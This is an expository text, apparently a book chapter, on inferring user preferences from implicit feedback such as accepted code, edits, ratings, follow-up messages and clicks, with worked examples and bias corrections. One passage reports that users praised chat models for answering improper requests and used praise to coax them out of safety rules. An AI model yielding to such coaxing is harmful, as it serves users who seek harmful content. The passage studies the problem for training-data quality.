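Of all the measures Ziegler and colleagues tried, acceptance rate correlated most strongly with the survey score, but the correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users. Surprisingly, survival of the accepted code had almost no correlation with the score. They propose that a rough suggestion the programmer can rework may help more than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. This is plausible, but the survey measured how productive people felt. The paper mentions a study in which 25 participants liked Copilot but did not finish their tasks measurably faster with it. Acceptance and the survey score may both reflect the pleasure of getting a suggestion that looks right.

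Acceptance also depends on who is programming and when. American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The hour itself mattered little. People who mostly programmed at weekends accepted more, and people working outside their usual hours accepted fewer. According to *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), accepted suggestions tend to come longer after the previous suggestion and in projects with less existing code. More hobbyists could therefore raise a product's acceptance rate without any change in its suggestions.

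Developers can also raise the acceptance rate by changing what counts as one suggestion. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of splitting each suggestion in half and showing the second half only if the user accepts the first. Suppose users accept 27 of 100 suggestions. If they accept the same 27 first halves and then the 27 second halves, they have accepted 54 of 127 suggestions. The rate rises from 27% to 43%, although users get no more useful code. The researchers consider the rate suitable for comparing small changes to a model but advise against using it as the only measure of quality.

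Later work has followed accepted code for longer. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) traced 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers who used an extension for a popular code editor. Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the suggestion. Most completions ended up either nearly intact or gone. The figures cover only completions that the researchers could trace over time, so they may not hold for all accepted code. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* reports a higher loss, with 62.2% of 452 accepted completions gone from the final program and only 13.7% intact.

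A suggestion that is later deleted may still have been useful. A programmer may accept it to see how a function works, then write her own version. She may also accept it because it is easier to read in place, in which case she is still evaluating it. Liang and colleagues found that removal was somewhat more common, at 23%, when the developer had first tried to customize the code, for example by changing a name or a value. Those cases look more like disappointment, because the developer had tried to make the code work before giving up on it.

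### What an edit shows

Edits contain more information than acceptance because the log can hold both the draft and the user's version. The usual summary is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Software may measure it in characters, words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).

Edit distance roughly measures how much text changed, but it is a poor measure of how bad the draft was. Suppose Ana changes "I would be grateful if you could send an engineer this week" to "Please send an engineer this week". She has replaced one word and deleted six, so the distance in words is 7. She then changes "The boiler broke on 3 March" to "The boiler broke on 5 March", a distance of 1. The second edit may matter far more if she later claims compensation. Moving a 40-word paragraph to the end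 of a long letter can add 80 to the distance (40 deletions and 40 insertions), although it takes only a few seconds.

Ana's edit is evidence that she considered the new letter better than the draft, but not that she considered it ideal. People tend to stop editing once a text is good enough, so she may correct the date and leave three clumsy paragraphs alone. *Coactive Learning*, by Shivaswamy and Joachims, introduced a method for systems such as search engines that assumes only that the user's version is an improvement. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, by Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), extended this approach to language models with an algorithm called CoRLL.

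Let R be the value of a text to the user, which only she knows. The theory assumes that

R(edited) − R(draft) ≥ α × [R(best) − R(draft)] − ξ

where R(best) is the value of the best possible text, α is the share of the possible improvement that her edit achieves, and ξ allows for edits that achieve less or make things worse. If the draft is worth 4, the edited letter 5.5 and the best letter 10, she has achieved 1.5 of a possible 6, so α is 0.25.

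Rearranging the inequality shows why small edits are enough to learn from:

R(best) − R(draft) ≤ [R(edited) − R(draft) + ξ] / α

The left side is how far the draft falls short of the best. If users reliably make a quarter of the possible improvement (α = 0.25) and their edits add only 1.5, the shortfall cannot be more than 6. If users are less thorough, the limit is looser. At α = 0.1, the same gain allows a shortfall of up to 15. As the assistant learns to make the improvements itself, users have less to add and the limit falls.

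The formula also shows why unedited text is hard to interpret. If a user leaves a draft alone, either it was already the best possible or ξ is large. The log is the same whether she was delighted with the letter or too tired to fix a mediocre one.

In each round of CoRLL, the assistant writes a draft, the user improves it, and the algorithm stores both versions, marking the edited one as better. The algorithm then updates the assistant with direct preference optimization, which makes the edited version more likely relative to the draft without needing a separate reward model.

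In the experiments, other language models simulated the users. For each task, the researchers trained an "expert" model, which also supplied the values of R. In the weakest form of feedback, the expert wrote several alternatives and the simulated user chose the worst one that still beat the draft. In another, the expert rewrote only the end of the draft. CoRLL improved the assistant in both cases, even when the expert rewrote just the last five tokens of a summary.

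Tucker and colleagues compared CoRLL, using the weakest feedback, with the standard method, in which the user picks the better of two answers from the assistant. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated the trained model's text above the original model's 67% of the time after CoRLL and 56% after the standard method. For helpful answers to general requests, the rates were 59% and 54%. The researchers also tested CoRLL with edits that made the text worse included. Late in training, these made up more than 35% of the edits to summaries and 45% of the edits to general answers, but GPT-4's judgments hardly changed.

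This is good evidence that an algorithm can learn from small improvements, but weaker evidence about edits made by people. Unlike a choice between two of the assistant's own answers, the simulated edits brought in text from a more capable model. A hurried user, however, may not write better than the assistant. Users' mistakes may also be systematic. If most users delete warnings to shorten a letter, for example, more data will not cancel out the error.

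### Inferring the reason for an edit

Comparing a draft with the user's edited version does not show why the user made the changes. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tried to infer the reason and state it in words. In their framework, PRELUDE, the assistant aims to reduce the edit distance between its drafts and the user's edited versions over many rounds. In each round, the assistant guesses the user's hidden preference, writes a draft to suit it, and sees the edited version.

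CIPHER uses a language model to guess a user's preferences from her edits. After a substantial edit, the model writes a short description of a preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". CIPHER stores the description with a numerical summary of the document. For a similar document, it retrieves the descriptions from the closest one or five past cases, merges them if there are several, and adds the result to the assistant's instructions. The underlying model stays the same, so personalization takes little computation. A user could also read and correct the stored descriptions.

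The researchers tested CIPHER on summarizing documents and writing emails, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user. The simulated user's preference depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The assistant was never told the type. The table gives the total edit distance in tokens, averaged over three runs.

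| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, inferred from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Assistant given the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut edits by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. But for summaries, applying one inferred preference to every document led to 35% more editing than learning nothing. This is a reason to be wary of building a single profile of a user's taste, since a request for bullet points in meeting notes is poor evidence of how the same person wants a letter of condolence to look.

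Fewer edits also do not prove that the system has correctly inferred what the user prefers. The researchers checked whether each inferred description was closer to the true preference for that document type than to the preferences for other types. The version of CIPHER with the fewest email edits passed this test only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some descriptions that failed the test may still have reduced edits because the email preferences overlapped, and several were for short or informal writing.

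Gao and colleagues also tested CIPHER with people in two small studies. In the first, seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER to the best competing method in 73% of them. In the second, three people edited summaries to fit an assigned preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written using the assigned preference itself. Because these editors were not expressing their own preferences, it is unclear how well CIPHER would work for ordinary users.

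Ordinary edits have more causes than the simulated ones. Liang and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits in their programming data, and it classed 56% as changes to what the code did, 14% as improvements in quality, 10% as customization and 9% as removal. A change to what the code does may correct a mistake, or it may be the next step in the programmer's work. An analyst can look for changes that the same person makes repeatedly in similar documents. If Ana shortens every letter to a company, she probably prefers short ones, whereas a change to one date probably means that the draft was wrong or she remembered something.

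### What a thumbs rating rates

A thumbs rating usually applies to a single answer. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that the data people can export from ChatGPT includes a list of the individual responses they rated. But a user may be rating more than that answer. If an assistant fails four times to fix a user's formula and she gives the fifth attempt a thumbs-up, the rating could mean that the answer is good, that the conversation ended well, or just that she is relieved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, therefore analyses each rating together with the earlier turns of the conversation.

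Some systems ask users to rate the whole conversation. In Amazon's Alexa Prize Challenge, users gave a rating at the end, according to *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024). *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that lets people who donate their chats to research rate both individual responses and whole conversations. Collecting both ratings from the same people is the cleanest way to find out whether a rating of the last answer depends on what came before.

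The timing of a rating limits what it can show. When Ana finishes reading her letter, she can judge its tone and length and check the date. She can't yet know whether the landlord will reply, and she may never find out whether the letter described his legal duties correctly. A thumbs-up at that moment is evidence about what she could judge. For the rest, the developer needs a second rating after she has used the letter, or an expert to check the facts. Bad ratings have the same limits. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, point out that a correct answer can frustrate a user who does not understand it.

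Users rarely rate responses. In a sample of 372 Google developers who regularly used an internal coding assistant in the spring of 2025, developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%) over nine weeks and left at least one rating in about 2% of conversations. Some products let users give only positive feedback. Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses "Love Reactions", which are also sparse, so an answer without one may have been bad, adequate or unread.

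The share of positive ratings varies widely between products. Of the sampled Claude ratings in *Who's in Charge?*, 75.7% were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. In *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020), users of a commercial search engine rated fewer than 0.001% of the direct answers shown, and gave about 17 negative ratings for every positive one. This gap is weak evidence of which product was better, because users rated different things through different buttons, and people who rate differ from those who don't. A change in this share within one product is more informative, as long as the button and the mix of users stay the same.

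### Leaving and session length

Leaving a chat is even more ambiguous than leaving a page of search results without a click, because users usually come only for the answer itself. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) counts a session as abandoned only if its final messages suggest it ended without resolution. That judgement depends on what users write, and many leave without a closing message. A useful further check is whether they return with the same problem or contact a human helpdesk about it.

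Session length is also ambiguous, since both short and long sessions can reflect success or failure. A user who asks about an exchange rate may send only one message because the answer was good, or because it was so bad that they went elsewhere. A thirty-message session may produce a finished business plan or consist of failed attempts to fix the same bug.

Nam and colleagues found that conversations in which developers expressed negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. This fits the idea that struggling users keep trying, but part of the difference may arise because longer conversations give users more chances to express negative sentiment. About 8% of follow-up messages were negative. If each had the same independent chance of being negative, a conversation with three follow-up messages would contain at least one negative message 23%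 of the time, and a conversation with nine would do so 55% of the time. Comparing the rate of negative messages at the same point in each conversation would remove much of this effect.

The assistant's manner also affects conversation length. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a "relational" persona increased the number of rounds per conversation by 16% to 18% among people who had first come to explore a subject, and by 17% to 18% among those who had first come to socialize. Users in the first group also created about 20% more files and goals, so some of their extra conversation may have been productive, which message counts alone would not have shown.

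Conversation length also varies greatly by task, and on some tasks most people leave after one answer whether they like it or not. In one sample in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), only 8.8% of visitors asked a second question, probably because many had short prompts that someone else had assigned. When the system reused a stored answer instead of writing a new one, visitors were about 24 percentage points less likely to vote for it, but the share who asked a second question did not detectably change.

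Finally, the analyst decides when a session ends. The persona experiment started a new session after 30 minutes without activity, and the researchers repeated the analysis with 60 and 90 minutes to check that the results held. If Ana returns to her letter after 45 minutes, the 30-minute rule counts two short sessions, while the other two rules count a single longer session. Anyone comparing session lengths between products should first check that the lengths were measured with the same rule.

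The table gives the most that each signal supports when there is no other evidence.

| Signal | Best-supported inference | Main confounder | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | The user wanted another answer | Curiosity or a technical fault | Remove faults, then ask a random sample why they clicked |
| Keeping the second answer | It was good enough to continue from | The first answer was hidden or harder to reach | Count only users who could return to the first |
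| Copying | She wanted the text elsewhere | Copying in order to test or compare | See whether the text survives in the final document |
| Accepting code | It looked useful at the time | Habits, type of project and size of suggestion | Compare the same users and tasks, and follow the code for longer |
| Sending unchanged | She was willing to use it | Errors she could not see or did not look for | Have an expert check a sample |
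| Editing | She thought her version better than the draft | New facts or a change of plan | Look for the same change in similar documents |
| Thumbs rating | She approved or disapproved of what she could judge at the time | Earlier turns and results still to come | Ask again after she has used the answer |
| Ending a chat | She stopped using the assistant for now | Success and giving up look alike | See whether she returns with the same problem |
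| Session length | She spent more or fewer turns on it | Difficulty of the task and the assistant's manner | Compare similar tasks and measure what she completed |

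## Reading the messages users write next

When Ana asked for her letter at half the length, she told the assistant what was wrong with the previous version. Her message is implicit feedback, but it contains more detail than a regeneration or a thumbs-down.

### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort the feedback in users' next messages into five types. The user may repeat or rephrase the request, point out an error and say how to fix it, point out an error without saying how to fix it, ask for clarification, or praise the answer. They count the first four as negative, although a request for clarification suggests that the answer was at least going in the right direction.

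In this invented conversation, Ana has asked for an invitation to her mother's birthday lunch.

| What the assistant produced | Ana's next message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A poem about birthdays | "Please write an invitation to my mother's birthday lunch." | Rephrasing |
| An invitation for Saturday | "That's the wrong day." | Error, no correction |
| An invitation for Friday | "No, the lunch is on Sunday." | Error, with correction |
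| An invitation for Sunday at noon | "Are you sure the restaurant is open then?" | Request for clarification |
| The restaurant's Sunday opening hours | "Perfect, thanks." | Praise |
| "You're welcome" | "Now suggest three presents." | No feedback |

The first message counts as feedback only because Ana had already made the same request. The types also differ in what a developer can learn from them. "No, the lunch is on Sunday" shows what the answer should have contained, while "That's the wrong day" shows only that it was wrong.

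To find out how common such messages are, one of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. Removing offensive and non-English chats left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. Those 77 chats had 101 instances of feedback: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 messages that pointed out an error and corrected it, 13 that pointed out an error without correcting it, and only 9 instances of praise. Correcting an assistant may improve its next answer, but users gain little by thanking it.

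The method relies on follow-up messages, so it provides no evidence when a user reads one answer and leaves. Only about a third of the million conversations were long enough for the researchers to use.

### How well a language model finds feedback

Labelling messages by hand is slow, so researchers use language models to do it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an open model, Mixtral, the five definitions and a whole conversation, and asked it to copy out each passage of feedback and name its type. A script then discarded any passage that did not appear in the conversation. The model returned 134 passages from the hand-labelled chats, of which 58 were actually feedback, a precision of 43%. It found 58% of the 101 real cases, a measure called recall. It named the right type for only 38 of those 58 passages.

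The definitions were essential. When the researchers asked the model for signs of satisfaction without listing any types, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the hand labels. Its confidence ratings did not help filter out mistakes, because it gave more than 96% of cases the highest rating.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) set a harder test in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS and from WildChat, a collection of chats from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. The researchers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

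Their detector, GPT-4o-mini prompted with worked examples, reached 61.1% precision and 35.9% recall. The researchers had found feedback in about 67 of every 100 messages. The detector flagged 39, of which 24 were correct, so it missed 43. Marking every message as feedback would have been right 67% of the time, compared with 42% for the detector. But the paper's separate results for positive, negative and neutral messages imply that only about a quarter of messages contained feedback, rather than 67%, so these rates are a rough guide at best.

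A count of flagged messages can still show a trend if the detector misses a similar share each month. It becomes misleading if the mix of users or tasks changes, because some people complain more bluntly than others and blunt complaints are probably easier to detect.

These tests compare the detector with other readers, who may misjudge what the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used 107 conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer. The researchers scored each method by its precision averaged over different levels of recall, so random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given only the user's message, and the best methods reached about 33%.

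Showing GPT-5.1 the assistant's previous answer as well lowered its score to about 20%. One likely reason is that it mistook changes of topic for dissatisfaction. In one example, the assistant explained how to write a search function, and the user then pasted in a line of code. GPT-5.1 classed this as dissatisfaction, but the user had not marked the answer as dissatisfying.

Comparing a message with the same user's previous one was more promising for methods that detect unusual messages. One such method's score rose from 20.0% to 32.8%. The comparison can help with a message like "SHORTER", which contains little information on its own.

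Human annotators also need a way to express doubt, because if they are forced to choose, their guesses are recorded as labels. Nam and colleagues had annotators read the user's message first and then, if it was ambiguous, the messages around it. Annotators who still could not decide after about three minutes chose "Cannot Judge".

### What users praise

Developers should not reward all praise, even if a detector identifies it perfectly. Liu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity score to compare random user messages with those whose answers had drawn praise or complaints. In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests instead of refusing. Many of the praised answers in the LMSYS data came from conversations in which users tried to talk the model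 out of its safety rules and offered praise as encouragement.

The difference in toxicity was small, and it depends on the same weak detector. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were also slightly clearer and more demanding than average, which is more reassuring. But a developer who trains on every "great, thanks" will still reward some harmful answers.

### Does the feedback improve an assistant?

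In a 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small language model that had never learned to chat, on about 8,400 praised answers. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 78% of the time. When the researchers instead trained the original on the same number of random conversations, it won 75% of the time, so most of the gain came from seeing chats of any kind.

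Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints adds anything. They selected user messages whose answers had drawn negative feedback and asked GPT-4o-mini to write new answers, either from the original message alone or with the first answer and the user's complaint as well. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. As a control, they also trained these models on new answers to random messages.

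They tested the trained models on MTBench, a set of 80 short questions that people wrote for testing models, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers, and higher scores are better. These are the results for models trained on WildChat data.

| Training answers | MTBench: Vicuna | MTBench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
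|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random messages | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to messages that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised both models' scores on MTBench but lowered them on WildBench. With LMSYS data, it raised only Vicuna's MTBench score and again lowered both models' WildBench scores.

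One possible reason is that a complaint often adds information missing from the original request. If a developer trains an assistant on Ana's first request paired with the shorter letter she later asked for, the assistant may learn to write short letters for everyone, including people who want a full account of the problem. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that WildBench requests tend to be clear and complete, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow the stated ones less closely.

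They also used a reward model to compare the new answers directly. For LMSYS, answers written with the complaint in view beat those written without it only 48% of the time when the reward model could also see the complaint, and 19% of the time when it could not.

### The reply: the judges are at fault

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback is useful but automatic judges fail to recognize the improvement. They had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise answers with and without the user's feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first checked whether each revision resolved the issue in the feedback. Separately, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

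The table gives the results for 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Issues resolved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Cases in which only the revision with feedback resolved the issue | 215 | 274 |
| Share of those cases in which the judge preferred that revision | 34% | 54% |

If the check for resolved issues is right, the judge should have preferred the corrected answer in nearly all the cases in the third row.

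The researchers also ran a controlled version in which they knew what was wrong. They took 500 difficult questions with good answers and had a model plant an error in each answer, in four ways. One planted error changed a database command for deleting inactive users so that it deleted every user. The large model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, the judge preferred that revision 54.6% of the time.

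Their explanation is that a model has trouble recognizing a correction it could not have made itself. To test this, they had the large model judge pairs of the small model's revisions. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback also contained more style changes, which the judge seems to have favored.

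The evidence from planted errors is fairly strong, because human annotators largely agreed with the automatic check there (kappa 0.81). On real conversations, the kappa was only 0.24, from 63 examples. This weakens the 34% and 54% figures, because the check also selected the cases behind them. If the check wrongly marked one revision as failed, the judge may have been right to prefer it.

Two points may help explain the kappa of 0.24, though neither makes the automatic check more accurate. First, kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when most labels are the same. If the annotator and the check each labeled 90% of cases "resolved", a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed in 86% of cases. Second, success in real conversations is hard to define. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people who judged whether WildChat users had completed their tasks reached a kappa of only 0.25, partly because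 some chats had no concrete task.

The check also favours revisions written with the user's feedback, because it measures whether an answer addresses the complaint in that feedback. A high score shows that the model followed the user's correction, which may have been mistaken.

The reply also covers only part of the feedback, because the researchers first used a model to remove complaints that reflected personal taste or circumstances, such as asking for a vegan version after requesting a pasta recipe. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. Liu and colleagues did not filter their data this way, so personal requests may explain some of their poor results.

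Finally, Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and did not train a model on the feedback. They expect the same pattern to hold in training but have not tested it. They also did not have people check the judge's choices between revisions, because the answers were too long and technical. Their results are good evidence that feedback helps a model improve the answer the feedback is about. The results do not show whether training on feedback improves answers for other users, which Liu and colleagues tested on WildBench.

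### Telling the judge what the user wanted

One way to help a judge that cannot recognize a correction is to tell it what the user asked for. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this as part of a method for turning complaints into training data. GPT-4 searched nearly 149,000 WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. It agreed with human annotators more on satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) than on dissatisfaction (0.50).

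GPT-4 then summarized what each user seemed to want, for example "concise and direct answers", and wrote a new answer to match. The researchers paired each new answer, as the preferred one, with the answer the user had complained about, as the rejected one, which produced 20,281 pairs. Because some users want harmful content, the researchers also told GPT-4 to keep its answers safe.

Training on these pairs raised the win rate of a small model, Phi 3, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a standard benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge and adjusts for length. But training on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 chose between answers without any user feedback, raised it to 32.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on users' complaints. Another model, Qwen 2, scored slightly higher when trained on the version of UltraFeedback with answers by GPT-4 (40.6%) than on the matching version of WildFeedback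 (39.4%).

The advantage was clearer on requests from other WildChat users. LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. When the judge also received a summary of what the user had wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8%. GPT-4 wrote the summaries, produced the preferred answers and judged the results, so it may have misread users in the same way at each stage. When people checked this kind of judging, GPT-4 agreed with them 57% of the time, while they agreed with each other 63% of the time.

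Other methods use the reply without first sorting it into types. Some rely on crude features such as its length or sentiment, while *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) has the model reconsider its own answer in light of the reply. For each token, the training signal is

log P(token, given the request and the reply) − log P(token, given the request alone)

Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", the assistant adds an explanation, and the user objects. If seeing the objection lowers the model's probability for the first word of the explanation from 0.5 to 0.05, that word gets a score of log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes it less likely. This gives feedback on the part of the answer that caused the problem, provided the model understands the objection. If the user has changed her mind, the model will learn to avoid an answer that was right at the time.

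When software can verify that a task is complete, a developer can use replies to supplement that check. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) does this for assistants that carry out tasks with simulated users. Adding the users' reactions to the verified result improved average performance across nine types of task. Most of the gain came in telecoms, where the reactions contained the most feedback, and performance fell in some other areas.

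## Correcting for what was shown and who responded

All the signals described so far come from items that a system showed and from users who chose to act. Biases enter the log in a fixed order. The system selects some items, then places them on the page. Users notice only some of the items, only some users respond, and the next model is trained on those responses. Analysts can correct for several of these biases, but only if they recorded what was on the screen or can randomize it.

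### What the system chose to show

If a news site never shows pensions articles to readers under 30, its log contains no clicks on pensions by those readers. No statistical correction can fill this gap, since there are no clicks to reweight. The site has to show such articles occasionally to a random sample of young readers, and record each display and the probability that the system would choose it.

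The gap also distorts tests of new recommenders. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that testing on old logs favours recommenders similar to the one in use when the logs were collected. They give the example of MovieLens, a research website that suggests films by finding patterns across users' past behaviour. Many researchers test their methods on its published data, and methods that work the same way as the site's recommender will probably do well.

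Popularity bias is a common result of showing items selectively. A popular item is displayed more often, so it gets more clicks, which lead to more displays. Suppose one article has 500 clicks from 10,000 displays and another has 8 clicks from 100. The first has far more clicks, but the second has the higher click rate, 8% against 5%. Comparing rates is fairer, but the 8% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the site should show the second article more often before drawing a conclusion.

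Using rates solves only part of the problem, because models that learn from many users at once also favour common tastes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) analyses this for recommenders that fill in missing ratings from a small number of shared patterns. Suppose 90 readers like only the same ten thrillers, and 10 readers like only the same ten poetry books. If each like counts as 1, the strength of a pattern (its singular value) is the square root of readers multiplied by books, which is √(90 × 10) = 30 for the thrillers and √(10 × 10) = 10 for the poetry. A model that can keep only one pattern keeps the thrillers and predicts no interest in poetry, even for the ten readers who like it. In the paper's model, the majority then gets good recommendations, while the minority gets popular items it does not want. More varied data or a model with room for more patterns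 would help.

### Where the item appeared and whether anyone noticed it

Position bias arises because people pay more attention to some places on the page than to others. Suppose a site shows items A and B 100 times each. A appears near the top of a list, where users examine an item 80% of the time, and B appears further down, where they examine an item 20% of the time.

| Item | Clicks from 100 displays | Chance that a user examines it | Clicks per examination |
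|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 0.8 | 24/80 = 0.30 |
| B | 9 | 0.2 | 9/20 = 0.45 |

A gets far more clicks, but users who examine B are more likely to click on it, so the correction reverses the order.

Inverse propensity weighting makes the same correction click by click. Let r be 1 if the user would click on the item after examining it, and 0 otherwise. Let o be 1 if she does examine it, which happens with probability p. The log contains a click only when both are 1, so c = o × r. Dividing by p gives, on average,

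E[c/p] = E[o] × r / p = p × r / p = r

Each click on B therefore counts as 1/0.2 = 5 clicks, one for the user who clicked and four for similar users who never looked that far down.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used this weighting to train search engines. They score a ranking by adding up the positions of all the relevant results, so a lower total is better. Nobody can calculate that total from a log, because users never saw many of the relevant results. The estimate is

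estimated total = sum, over clicked results, of (position in the new ranking / p)

If a user clicked on a result where p was 0.2 and the new ranking puts it third, it adds 3/0.2 = 15 to the sum. By the argument above, the estimate equals the true total on average. Results without a click add nothing, so the engineer does not have to decide whether the user rejected or missed them. Unlike the "skipped above" rule, the method does not systematically favour lower results.

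The proof requires that every relevant result has some chance of being seen and that p depends only on things the engineer can observe. It also assumes at first that users click on every relevant result they examine and on nothing else. Joachims and colleagues show that, given enough data, training still finds the best ranking when users make mistakes, as long as they click on relevant results more often than on irrelevant ones and the error rates are the same at every position. The trust bias in the eye-tracking study violates the last condition, so correcting for attention alone would leave some of the bias.

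Attention is much less of a problem on apps that show one video at a time. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) note in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that users of these apps at least briefly consider every video, because each one fills the screen and starts to play.

### Estimating the propensities

Engineers rarely know p in advance, but they can estimate it by swapping results. On a search engine for scientific articles, Joachims and colleagues spent seven days swapping the top result with the result at a randomly chosen position among the first 21. If top-ranked results get clicks 40% of the time when left in place and 10% of the time when moved to position 5, the propensity at position 5 is a quarter of that at position 1. These ratios are enough to compare rankings, because multiplying every propensity by the same number does not change which ranking scores best.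 The ratios also partly account for the extra trust people place in the first result, because they are based on clicks rather than eye movements.

The researchers then trained two rankers on 21 days of ordinary clicks, one with the weights and one without. They compared rankers in pairs by merging both sets of results into one list and counting which ranker's results users clicked. The weighted ranker won 95 of these comparisons against the unweighted one, lost 60 and tied 102. It won 87, lost 48 and tied 83 against the engine's existing hand-tuned ranker.

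A company that doesn't want to run swaps can use past data if it has tested several rankers. Those rankers will have shown the same result at different positions to different users, so the company can compare the click rates at those positions in the same way.

If the items never change position, the log may fit several explanations equally well, however much data it contains. Suppose A always appears first and gets clicks 20% of the time, while B always appears second and gets clicks 10% of the time. The two may be equally good, with half as many people looking at the second position, or everyone may look at both and A may be twice as appealing.

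Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, study this problem in a type of model that many companies use, in which

P(click) = σ(θ + γ)

where θ is a score for the position and γ is a score for the item's relevance. If each item appears at only one position, adding 1 to θ there and subtracting 1 from γ for every item shown there leaves all the predicted clicks unchanged. Swaps solve this, and an item need not appear everywhere. If some items appear at positions 1 and 2 and others at positions 2 and 3, all three positions can be compared. Swaps are also unnecessary when items with similar features appear at different positions and the model gives similar items similar relevance scores.

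The old ranking can still distort a model's estimates if the model omits something that affects both the ranking and the clicks. Suppose a shop's ranker moves products with fast delivery to the top, and customers click on them partly for that reason. A new model with no information about delivery may attribute the extra clicks to the top position and overestimate position bias. In simulations, Hager and colleagues found that such errors grew as the ranking that produced the log became less random. A model that could represent the simulated users' behaviour correctly avoided these errors, even when it learned from a strongly ordered ranking. The researchers advise checking whether a model's prediction errors are related to where the old system placed the items.

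### Variance and wrong propensities

The correction reduces bias but makes estimates less certain. In the example of A and B, the corrected rates are 0.30 and 0.45, but B's rate has a standard error of about 0.14 because B has only nine clicks and each counts five times. The difference of 0.15 is roughly one standard error, so 100 displays each are not enough to conclude that B is better. With 1,000 displays each and the same click rates, the difference would be about three standard errors.

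The result also depends on the estimate of p. If users really examined B's position 40% of the time, B's corrected rate would be 0.225, below A's. B ranks above A only if the true figure is under 30%.

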